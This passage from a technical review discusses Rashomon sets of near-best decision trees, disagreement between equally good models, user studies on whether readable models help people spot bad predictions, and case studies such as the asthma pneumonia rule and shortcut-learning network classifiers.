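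Later programs are faster or cover more kinds of data. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes one that lists trees in order of score, best first, so a user can stop after any number. The program in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) saves time by estimating how well each split could turn out and dropping those that look too poor. It can miss some trees, but where the researchers could compare its results with the full set, it found more than 98 per cent of the trees on average. On a dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, compared with about 34 hours for SORTeD.

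These programs need yes-or-no features, so users first reduce a feature such as income to a few possible thresholds. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program to list the exact set while using the order of numerical values. On one income dataset, this took about 39 hours, and an approximate version took about five minutes. The tests also showed that users who allow only a few thresholds can miss good trees, important features and people who get conflicting predictions. As the program added thresholds, it usually found the important features early, but the number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to settle. A lender that allowed only a few debt thresholds could therefore underestimate how much equally good trees disagree.

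### What a near-tie means for validation

A split that won by one loan is weak evidence that its feature matters more than the runner-up. An explanation of the split therefore gives little reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. The lender may still have good reasons to think that debt strains households in every town, but those reasons come from knowledge about households, because the records support an explanation based on new jobs equally well.

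Looking at all the near-best trees gives better evidence. In the loan example, income appears in all ten best trees, while debt and job length appear in eight each. Yet the greedy learner ranked income last of the three as a first split, and a reader of the original loan tree would probably have guessed that debt was indispensable.

Xin and colleagues make this comparison by calculating the lowest and highest importance of each feature across the whole set of good trees. In survey data on whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, how often they already went to bars was the most important feature in every good tree. This means the feature was not chosen by chance over an equally good one. But all these trees were selected for fitting the old data, so a feature they all depend on could still stop predicting the outcome in a new town.

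### Disagreement as a warning

Trees that perform equally well overall can still disagree about many individual cases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports an ambiguity of 52 per cent for a set of more than two million near-best trees, meaning that at least one tree in the set contradicts the reference prediction in 52 per cent of cases. One tree that differs is enough for a case to count, so ambiguity can only rise as the set grows, and a high value does not mean that the trees are evenly divided.

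Comparing two trees' predictions gives a clearer signal and does not require outcome data. When there are only two possible predictions and the trees disagree about an applicant, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree about a share h of applicants, their error rates add up to at least h, so at least one tree is wrong about h/2 or more of the applicants. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use similar reasoning in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* to show that the two error rates differ by at most h.

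Suppose that in a town where a warehouse has just opened, 30 per cent of applicants have low debts, low incomes and new jobs, and another 10 per cent have high debts, low incomes and long-held jobs. The loan tree and the tree based on job length make different predictions for all of these people, so their predictions now differ for 40 per cent of applicants, compared with 10 per cent before. One tree must be wrong each time they differ, so at least one of them is wrong about 20 per cent or more of the applicants. The lender can work this out before anyone has repaid or defaulted. The lender could not have learned of the problem with the 30 per cent from the loan tree's leaf counts, because those applicants all go to leaf A, where the tree was wrong about only 6 of the 60 original loans (10 per cent).

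Agreement among trees doesn't mean their predictions are reliable. All ten of the best loan trees predict "repays" for anyone who earns at least 30,000. If a firm closes and many of its well-paid staff default, all ten trees will be wrong about them but will disagree no more often than before. More generally, a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged cannot affect how often trees disagree.

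*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) tested five policies that behaved identically in a task with five jobs to complete. When the number of jobs rose to between six and ten, their behaviour and success rates diverged. This confirms that models that are indistinguishable under old conditions can differ under new ones, although these policies were not near-best trees for tabular data.

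Hsu and colleagues altered inputs to make the best tree fail, then gave them to other trees in the Rashomon set. Trees that had disagreed more with the best tree on the unaltered data tended to resist the attack better. Disagreement on ordinary cases therefore gave some indication of which trees would fail together, though this may not hold for shifts other than deliberate attacks on one tree.

In *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026), Bonasera and Pisinger accounted for disagreement between near-best trees when deciding how much a restaurant should order. A tree's forecast for a given day comes from the past days in the same leaf, so trees that group the days differently give different forecasts. They looked for an order that meets its targets under as large a set of near-best trees as possible. Compared with orders based on the best tree alone,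 this lowered the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes by 8.3 per cent, with no significant change in the overall average.

None of these three studies measures whether errors under a natural shift concentrate where near-best trees disagree. A lender would need to know this to decide how much disagreement should stop it from lending. For now, only the lower limit of h/2 is certain, and any claim beyond that is a reasonable guess.

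### Whether instability is a problem for trees in particular

A defender of trees can reply that the structure may change while the predictions barely do. By Bertsimas and Digalakis's measure, the loan tree is 1.7 per cent away from the version that splits on income first, although their predictions match for every possible applicant. The measure is useful for a doctor who has to relearn a tree after each update, but it is a poor guide to how many patients will get a different prediction.

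The set of good trees also changes less than the best tree does. Xin and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the cases from a dataset and found that trees with good scores on the full data usually still had good scores, even when a different tree became the best. Similarly, when one loan was replaced, the loan tree went from 13 mistakes to 14 and its rival from 13 to 12, so the rival became the better tree but both still scored well.

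Hsu and colleagues changed up to 6 per cent of the cases in four datasets, and more than 80 per cent of the trees remained in the set. However, they also relaxed the tolerance by twice the share of cases changed, or 12 percentage points at the upper end, which weakens the result. They prove a similar result for covariate shift, but only for very small shifts. With a final tolerance of 5 percentage points, the guarantee would hold only until the share of applicants with high debt rose from 40 per cent to about 41.2 per cent, if nothing else changed. Even within that limit, the trees are only guaranteed to stay close to the best available one, and all of them may become less accurate.

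So a lender that only wants a low error rate on applicants like its past ones can largely ignore which near-best tree it has. Instability matters more if the lender reads the splits as reasons, or if the mix of applicants shifts towards people whom the trees classify differently.

Black-box models have the same multiplicity. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that many real datasets allow numerous equally good models. Hsu and colleagues point out that developers routinely produce such models by changing random seeds or training settings, usually without thinking of them as a set. A lender could train a neural network ten times and count the disagreements, as with trees, and the h/2 limit would still apply. The votes of the trees in a random forest give a similar signal. Breiman developed random forests mainly to improve stability,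 though he conceded that averaging was not a cure-all and hoped for a more stable single tree.

With small trees, unlike most other kinds of model, a program can list all the good alternatives, and a person can then see which features those trees share. Someone who receives only one printed tree can't make this comparison.

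## Do people who can see how a model works notice when it is wrong?

Someone who has only one printed tree can still compare it with what they know. A doctor who knew that intensive-care patients often survive with high LDH could have objected to the Wuhan tree on reading its first split. Most experiments on readable models test only whether people can work out what a model predicts. The best evidence on whether people notice bad predictions comes from experiments with linear formulas, which are readable in a different way from trees.

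### Following a tree correctly

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with step-by-step instructions for the arithmetic in the last two. Participants first worked out a model's answer for one input. They then saw a slightly different input and had to say what the answer would be now, without space to redo the calculation. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would have been right half the time. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried:

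| Model | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did clearly better with trees than with the other two models, but 77 per cent is a low score for a model that anyone is supposed to be able to follow. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, and half of them guessed right, only about 54 per cent could follow it. The task was harder than reading the loan tree, because the features were numbers with names such as "a" and "b" and the trees had no depth limit. Accuracy on trees fell as the path to the answer became longer. The other two models showed no such trend, perhaps because the work they required varied less.

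Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues got much better results from people with a background in computing. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), they used trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as birds and fish. All 69 respondents did the first task below, and 52 did all four:

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
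| Say whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change to put an animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find the property that makes a few members of a class unusual | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The familiar subject and the small trees probably explain part of the difference from Slack and colleagues' results. How far down the tree people had to look slowed them most. The number of leaves mattered less, and neither had much effect on accuracy. Slack and colleagues mention similar findings from six earlier studies with 900 participants, in which more complex sets of rules slowed readers but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. People seem able to make up for some complexity by taking longer, though the falling accuracy on longer paths suggests a limit.

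A tree diagram is also not always the easiest way to read a set of rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared three formats. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants, business students who had never used any of the formats, did best with tables in which each case matches exactly one entry. The loan tree's three leaves, listed with a range of debt and income for each, form a table of this kind.

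The fourth of Piltaver and colleagues' tasks comes closest to an auditor's work. In one tree, most birds reach a leaf for flying animals but a few reach another leaf, and respondents have to spot that those few are flightless. This requires looking over the whole tree, not just one path. Respondents with a doctorate in data mining got 89 per cent of these questions right, compared with 64 per cent for students. The two groups did equally well at checking whether a tree agreed with a statement.

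### Understanding a poor model

People can understand a decision tree well without learning whether its predictions are good. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested 46 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The students read a 31-node surrogate tree and a rule list, both built to imitate a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a patient decides the prediction.

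Across five questions, students did significantly better with a decision tree than with a rule list, even though the tree was much larger. One question about the list required them to see that only the first three rules mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. 65 per cent answered it correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the corresponding question about the tree. A rule in a list applies only if no earlier rule did, so readers have to keep the earlier rules in mind, whereas a path in a tree shows all its conditions.

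But the random forest had an F1 score of only 0.24. About 11.8 per cent of the patients had diabetes, and if the test patients had the same rate, labelling everyone as high-risk would have scored about 0.21. A student could answer every question about the tree correctly without discovering how poorly the forest performed, because the questions were about what the tree predicts and how changes to a patient's details would affect the prediction.

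Bastani and colleagues also asked the students to check a tree against a requirement. This tree imitated a program that balances a pole by moving a cart, and its decisions should not depend on the cart's position. When the researchers stated this requirement and asked whether the tree met it, most students answered correctly. They could therefore recognise a violation when told what to look for, but people who use a model at work usually aren't told.

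### The overpriced apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood.

The model was a linear regression, not a tree, so it multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. The simpler of two versions used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The other version used six more features but gave these two the same weights. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same rounded prediction.

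The first experiment split 1,250 participants into five groups. One group saw the weights of a two-feature model, and another saw the weights of an eight-feature model. Two more groups saw the same models as black boxes, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. After practicing on ten apartments and seeing their actual prices, participants with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

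The last two apartments were unusual. One was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it predicts a price $700,000 higher for the invented apartment than for the same one with a single bathroom. Anyone who noticed the problem should have estimated a price well below the model's.

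As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On the ten ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model's errors were smaller than theirs. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people's estimates were from the model's, so a much larger benefit is unlikely.

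For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second, which repeated the first with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States. If estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the weights would be closer to the inflated price than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second, compared with 50% if the weights made no difference. The effect is modest, but advocates of readable models would expect the opposite.

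The invented apartment had no actual price, so calling the model's prediction "inflated" rests partly on the researchers' judgement. The real apartment with two bathrooms had a known selling price, so it provides a check. For this apartment, people who saw the model's weights did not differ significantly from those who didn't in how far they departed from its prediction. But in both experiments, people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the actual selling price.

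People without a model made better estimates for this apartment than people with one, but worse estimates for ordinary apartments. The model improved people's estimates when its predictions were good and worsened them when its predictions were bad. Seeing the model's weights did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

People who saw a longer formula, with all eight weights, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it gave the same result in both experiments.

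### Why seeing the formula made things worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the model's weights distracted people from the apartment's details. Someone working out how much three bathrooms add to the price may not notice that three is odd for a one-bedroom apartment.

The order of the questions may also have contributed, because participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and an earlier guess can influence a later one. People who knew the formula could work out the inflated figure. People with a black box apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed too low a prediction. That mistake may have helped them arrive at a more sensible price of their own.

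In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they knew there would be a model. When they saw its predictions and revised their estimates, showing the weights made no significant difference on either unusual apartment, possibly because people had already looked closely at each one. Calling the black box a "human expert" also made no difference to how closely people followed it.

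The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the idea about attention directly. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, and half of them saw a message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Both unusual apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and one measured only 350 square feet. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who did not, by about 0.36 standard deviations. Guessing the model's prediction cannot explain this difference, since participants skipped that step.

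When participants saw the message, their estimates moved further from the model's prices, and the difference between the clear model and the black box was no longer significant. This fits the explanation that the weights distract people. But the message also asked participants to take the unusual layout into account, which comes close to telling them to adjust the price. For the smaller apartment, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations between the clear model and the black box remained in the same direction, though it could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a specific warning helps, but it is less clear that the warning fully removes the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

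### Whether a tree would do better

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say their results may not apply to some models, including decision trees. Trees might distract people less, because getting one prediction from a tree takes only a few comparisons and no arithmetic. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people also found a tree easier to follow than a logistic regression, which is another kind of weighted sum.

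But a path can also distract from the case. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 a year and has debt payments of 48,000, a debt ratio of 1.2. A clerk using the loan tree sees that the ratio is above 0.4 and the income is above 30,000, and reads off "repays". The tree gives the same answer for a ratio of 0.41, and nothing on the path prompts the clerk to ask how anyone can pay out more than they earn. Without the tree, the clerk would probably have asked. This is a conjecture, but the mistake would be similar to adding $350,000 for a third bathroom.

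Trees may also make errors harder to notice, because their predictions rarely look absurd. A linear formula can predict an enormous price for a tiny apartment. A tree normally predicts the average price of the past cases in a leaf, so its prediction stays within the range of prices already seen. The loan tree can predict only "repays" or "defaults", and neither looks strange on its own.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, software that warns users about unusual inputs. For a tree, a simple version would store the lowest and highest value of each feature among the past cases in each leaf. It would flag the applicant with a debt ratio of 1.2 if no past borrower in leaf B had a ratio that high. It could still miss the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms if the leaf also contained ordinary one-bedroom apartments and large apartments with three bathrooms, because only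 the combination is unusual. Catching that would require checking combinations of features, which would work equally well for a black box.

They also suggest having users make their own estimate before seeing the model's, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. The third experiment gives some support to the first suggestion, but it also changed other parts of the task, such as the number of practice apartments.

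### Data scientists and their tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied professionals rather than members of the public. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), they examined how data scientists use two tools, observing 11 data scientists and surveying 197. InterpretML builds readable models that add up a separate curve for each feature, while SHAP uses Shapley values to explain predictions, including those of black boxes. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) summarises the finding as evidence that data scientists often misuse such tools and trust the results too much. It also cites a study in which users of clinical decision support systems relied too heavily on the systems' recommendations over their own expertise.

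These findings make it less likely that inexperience explains the results of the apartment experiments. But they don't show that professionals do worse with readable models than with black boxes, because the study of data scientists examined how they used interpretability tools. It didn't compare a group given a readable model with a group given the same model as a black box.

Practitioners themselves describe interpretability as part of how they check models. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, in fields including banking, health care and transport. Their interviewees described several kinds of checks:

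- building test cases for which the right behaviour is known, often with help from people who know the field;
- looking for edge cases, where a model is uncertain or may behave unexpectedly;
- ranking the features by importance and asking whether the ranking is plausible;
- comparing a new model with earlier versions.

One consultant said the most important features are usually banal and the interesting ones start at about the fifth or sixth. A reader who checks only the top splits of a tree could miss the interesting features. The reader might also be reassured because the top splits look sensible, as the first split of the Wuhan tree did.

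Several of these checks also work on a black box, including running test cases, looking for edge cases and comparing two versions. A readable model helps people decide which cases to try. The lender could see that leaf B has no upper limit on debt and test an applicant with a ratio of 1.2. With a black box, the lender would have to think of this case without seeing the rule.

Hong and colleagues also found that people who build models have to tell others how far to trust a model and under what conditions it may fail. They often work with colleagues Hong and colleagues call "model breakers", who know the field and whose role is to find problems. These include doctors, business analysts, product managers and legal auditors. Many interviewees said problems appear after a model goes into use, when the world has changed and the model no longer fits it, or when the surrounding software goes wrong.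 An engineer may then spend days finding out whether the model is at fault.

Some interviewees described using an explanation as evidence for a decision when the model and the user agree. This is risky because the explanation comes from the same model as the prediction, so it isn't independent evidence. The path to leaf B supports "repays" for every applicant who reaches that leaf, including those who will default. The path is useful evidence only if the reader has an independent reason to think that high earners with high debts repay.

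The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners try to do, but not of how many errors they catch. They did not measure whether teams with a readable model found more faults than teams without one. Hong and colleagues also found their interviewees through professional contacts and chose people with experience of interpretability or of communicating model results, who may value interpretability more than others do.

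### From pricing apartments to auditing a tree

Although seeing the apartment model's weights made participants less likely to correct an error, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used those weights to foresee the model's errors. They explain that they designed the unusual apartments by looking at the formula, which obviously overvalued additional bathrooms. They add that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

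The researchers were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants were trying to estimate prices. The researchers also understood how linear models go wrong and did not have to price a dozen apartments in one sitting. Participants received a fixed payment of $1 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for spotting a mistake. The experiments did not test these differences separately, but the effect of the warning message suggests that knowing where to look helps a lot. Piltaver and colleagues' results suggest that expertise helps too, at least when the task requires looking at the whole tree.

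Loan officers and doctors who use a tree every day are in much the same position as the participants. They work through one case after another to reach decisions, not to test the model. They know more about their field and have more at stake, which should help, but an organisation should not count on them to catch errors just because they can see the tree. It would do better to have them assess each case before they see the prediction, and to warn them when a case is unlike the ones used to build the tree.

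For an expert auditing a tree before anyone uses it, the researchers' own success and the students' ability to check the cart's tree against a requirement are more relevant than the results for members of the public. In both examples, people knew what kind of fault they were looking for. An auditor of the Wuhan tree could likewise have asked whether patients with an LDH above 365 often survive, but only if the question had occurred to them. It is harder to catch a fault that nobody thinks to look for, such as a tree having been built only from final blood samples when the printed version gives no sampling time.

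A direct test would ask experts to find faults that researchers had planted in a tree. Half of the experts would see the tree, and the others could only enter inputs and see the predictions. Both groups would have the same amount of time and background information. None of the experiments described here did this. Such a test would also need to count false alarms, because a reader can object to a sound split. For example, someone might see the redundant debt condition on the path to leaf B and conclude that the tree rewards people for being in debt.

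## When has reading a tree exposed a fault?

Without an experiment that plants faults in a tree, the best evidence that experts can find such faults comes from real cases. In some, people read a model they were thinking of using. In others, they read a surrogate tree that imitated a black box, or a tree fitted to a record of another system's errors. The cases differ in what the readers already had to know, whether they foresaw errors or explained ones they had already seen, and whether an ordinary test on held-out data would have revealed the same fault.

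### The asthma rule

The best-known case comes from a pneumonia project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The aim was to admit patients at high risk of death and treat the others at home, so researchers trained several kinds of model to predict who would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

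Another method learned if-then rules, which a person can read like the paths of a tree. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although pneumonia is much more dangerous for people with asthma if they don't get hospital care. The rule described the data correctly because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without that treatment.

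The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They reasoned that networks trained on the same data must have learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate, because they could see its weight for asthma and change it.

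This is a clear example of failure anticipation, because the researchers identified which patients would be in danger, and why, before any hospital had relied on the models. They needed two facts that the rule does not contain. They became suspicious because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the pattern because they knew where hospitals sent asthmatic patients.

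A test on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault. Asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate. The error would have appeared only once hospitals acted on the predictions, because this would have changed the patients' treatment and therefore their chance of dying, a conditional shift caused by using the model. In a talk on transparent models, Caruana (2017) argues that a medical model is not safe to use until an expert has understood it, even if it has an AUC of 0.95 on data from a million patients.

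The researchers could also have found this fault in a neural network by comparing its predictions for the same patient with and without asthma, but they knew to look at asthma because they had read the rule.

### A shortcut in a traffic classifier

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) used surrogate trees to examine published models that classify internet traffic. The paper's program, Trustee, fits a tree to a model's predictions on a sample of the data. It then adds the cases where the tree and the model disagree, labeled with the model's predictions, and fits another tree. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one whose predictions best match the model's, and cuts it down to the few paths that handle the most cases. Because a single run can produce an unusual tree, Trustee repeats the process about ten times and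 selects the tree that agrees most with the others.

One of the models was a neural network that detects whether traffic is passing through a virtual private network (VPN), a type of encrypted connection. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9 per cent. The network's input is the first 784 bytes of each session, each a number from 0 to 255. Trustee produced a tree with only three splits, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. The tree matched the network's prediction on every test case, so its fidelity was 1.00.

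Jacobs and colleagues could interpret the splits only after working out what these bytes contained. Every ordinary session in the dataset began with an Ethernet header, which includes the hardware addresses of the machines involved. About 90 per cent of the VPN sessions had no such header, so all their later bytes were in different positions. In most VPN sessions, byte 49 was a code for the transport protocol, with a value of 6 or 17. In ordinary sessions, it was part of the hardware address of a machine used to generate the data, and its value was nearly always higher. Testing whether byte 49 was at most 17 therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it had nothing to do with VPNs. The other two splits dealt with exceptions, such as two machines whose addresses had a low number in that position.

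If the network worked like the tree, changing these three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic should have made it misclassify all of them. Jacobs and colleagues tried this, and then altered longer stretches of bytes:

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

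Changing the three bytes made no difference. The tree had matched all the network's test predictions, yet it was wrong about how the network would respond to a change. The shifted headers gave the network many ways to tell the two groups apart, and the tree showed only one of them. Fidelity measures whether two models give the same answers on the available data, not whether they use the same features. The loan trees based on debt and on job length, for example, can agree about most applicants for different reasons.

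The broader diagnosis, that the network relied on the headers, had stronger support. Altering the first 128 bytes reduced the network's performance to chance. This decline may be partly because the altered sessions were unlike anything in the training data, but the shifted headers are visible in the dataset itself.

Finding the fault required detailed knowledge of how computers format network traffic. Testing on held-out sessions could not have revealed it, because those sessions had the same shifted headers. Testing on traffic recorded elsewhere probably would have revealed it without anyone reading a tree.

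### Predicting missed attacks

Jacobs and colleagues also examined a random forest that detects several kinds of attack, including Heartbleed. In a Heartbleed attack, an attacker sends a server a message with an overstated length, and a vulnerable server pads its reply to that length with data from its memory. Other researchers had reported precision and recall above 99 per cent for models trained on the same dataset.

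The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, so Jacobs and colleagues cut it down to three main paths. Its first split identified every Heartbleed attack by the size of the largest packet that the server sent back. When the researchers removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The original recordings showed that this was because the people who staged the attacks had never closed the connection between messages.

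This suggested that the forest might miss attacks that did close the connection. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 such attacks with the same tool, and the forest detected none, so they had correctly foreseen when it would fail. They found the weakness by asking what the forest could be using besides packet size. The tree's first split alone would have misled them, because the new attacks produced packets of about the same size as before and that split would still have caught them.

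The published scores were also weak evidence. Jacobs and colleagues set aside a quarter of the data for testing, and that quarter included only three Heartbleed cases. Even if a model detects all three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate extends down to about 29 per cent.

Another attack detector had an F1 score of 0.999. Its surrogate tree relied on the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that limits how far the packet can travel. The counter starts at a value that depends on the sender's operating system and falls as the packet crosses networks. In this dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter indicated which machines had sent a packet rather than whether it was part of an attack.

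Jacobs and colleagues then tested the detector on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, using alerts from a separate detection program as labels. The average F1 score fell to 0.282, and the detector missed all 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. The test was enough to expose this failure without the tree, but the tree helped explain one of the results afterwards. The detector had recognised some port scans, which are searches for open entry points, because most scans in its training data consisted of a single packet. Most scans on the campus network had a second packet, so the detector missed them.

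### The Pong agent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents that take a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. They trained the trees with VIPER, the method used to train the Pong controller that Bastani and colleagues verified.

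Delfosse and colleagues examined the path that the tree followed at one moment in a game of Atari Pong. The tree compared the heights of the two players' paddles and largely ignored the ball, even though the point of the game is to hit it. They then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was above 0.99, so an agent could play well by tracking the paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

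To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Their agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary neural network agents that work directly from the screen image. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had shown nothing suspicious about the network agents, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly. The tree's path was more informative because it showed which objects the agent compared.

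The result is less conclusive for the network agents, because a screen without an opponent is also unfamiliar to them. For the tree agents, Delfosse and colleagues found further support by removing the opponent from the list of objects used as input. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

Delfosse and colleagues describe this fault as previously unknown, although researchers have used Pong as a test for years. More ordinary games would not have revealed it, since the opponent always follows the ball. Hiding the opponent would expose the fault in any agent, readable or not, but reading the path gave the researchers a reason to try it. The features also helped, because it is easy to question a split on the distance between two paddles, and they would have learned little from one on the brightness of a single pixel.

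Other faults are obvious without a tree. In the game Kangaroo, agents learned to collect points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor instead of climbing up to rescue a young kangaroo. Anyone could discover this by watching the agents play or checking whether they complete the level.

### Trees fitted to errors

To describe where another model goes wrong, someone runs it on cases with known outcomes, marks each prediction as right or wrong, and fits a tree to those marks. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, which describes such trees for image classifiers, defines two measures for each leaf:

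- leaf error rate = errors in the leaf ÷ cases in the leaf;
- error coverage = errors in the leaf ÷ all errors.

A leaf with a high error rate but low coverage describes a rare problem. A leaf with high coverage may simply contain most of the cases. The loan tree's three regions, with the test results from the lender's existing branches, show how the measures differ:

| Leaf | Loans | Errors | Leaf error rate | Error coverage |
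|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30 | 5% | one third |
| B | 300 | 30 | 10% | one third |
| C | 100 | 30 | 30% | one third |

Each leaf contains a third of the errors, but they are much more concentrated in leaf C. The score for a whole tree is the sum of each leaf's error rate multiplied by its error coverage. Here it is (5 + 10 + 30)/3 = 15 per cent, compared with an overall error rate of 9 per cent. Because the coverages add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of the leaf error rates, so at least one leaf must have an error rate at least as high as the score.

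Ordinary accuracy measures would not show this. Most predictions in leaf C are right, so a tree that predicts the majority result in each leaf would never predict an error. It would look useless for finding errors, even though leaf C is the obvious place to look.

Images do not come with named features such as debt or income, so the image study takes features from inside a second neural network, and people work out what each one represents from sample images and heat maps. In one example, a widely used classifier failed to recognise 31 per cent of purse images. The error rate was 42 per cent among images with a low value for a feature that seemed to represent a buckle. These images accounted for 64 per cent of the errors, which implies an error rate of about 21 per cent for the other purse images. When the classifier labelled a dog a Rhodesian ridgeback, it was also more likely to be wrong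 if the dog had no collar.

This kind of tree is built from errors that ordinary testing has already found, which it sorts into groups. The image study says that its purpose is to guide engineers, not to predict failure. An engineer could still use the groups to anticipate trouble, for example if a shop plans to use the classifier on purses without buckles. Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant or just overemphasised takes human judgement. In a study with 14 machine learning practitioners, all could describe the features for at least one of the two groups of images they examined, and ten could do so for both. One noticed that a feature used to recognise seat belts looked like a detector of hair. The study did not measure whether the practitioners' proposed fixes worked.

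Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, went further and predicted the results of new tests. They studied engineering systems such as an aircraft autopilot and a program that manages network traffic. Some tests of such systems fail only because the input is unreasonable, such as asking the autopilot to climb while the aircraft's nose points down. To identify these inputs, they ran simulated tests and learned rules for when a test fails. Across the systems they studied, the rules predicted test results with an average accuracy of 83 per cent. This is failure anticipation, but it required extensive testing and applies only to the range of inputs tested.

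People then had to work out what the rules meant. An aircraft handbook confirmed that 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described unreasonable inputs. The other nine could describe either unreasonable inputs or real autopilot faults. A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules for the traffic program. He could have guessed most of them, but one, which limited the combined traffic in three classes, was new to him. The program's source code confirmed that these classes had priority over the others.

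Jodat and colleagues chose rules over trees because trees can repeat the same series of splits in several places. In their comparison, trees produced 40 per cent more rules, with 10 per cent more conditions. However, they took the settings for the trees from an earlier method and did not test which format people understood better. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students did better with a tree than with a rule list. But the students had to read that list in order, whereas a reader can check each of the autopilot rules separately.

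### Faults that readers missed

Case reports cannot show how often reading a model exposes a fault, because the number of faults that readers missed is unknown. If researchers publish 20 faults that they found by reading, they may have missed two others and found 91 per cent, or missed 380 and found 5 per cent. Researchers also have little reason to publish a case in which they read a tree, noticed nothing and later discovered a fault through testing.

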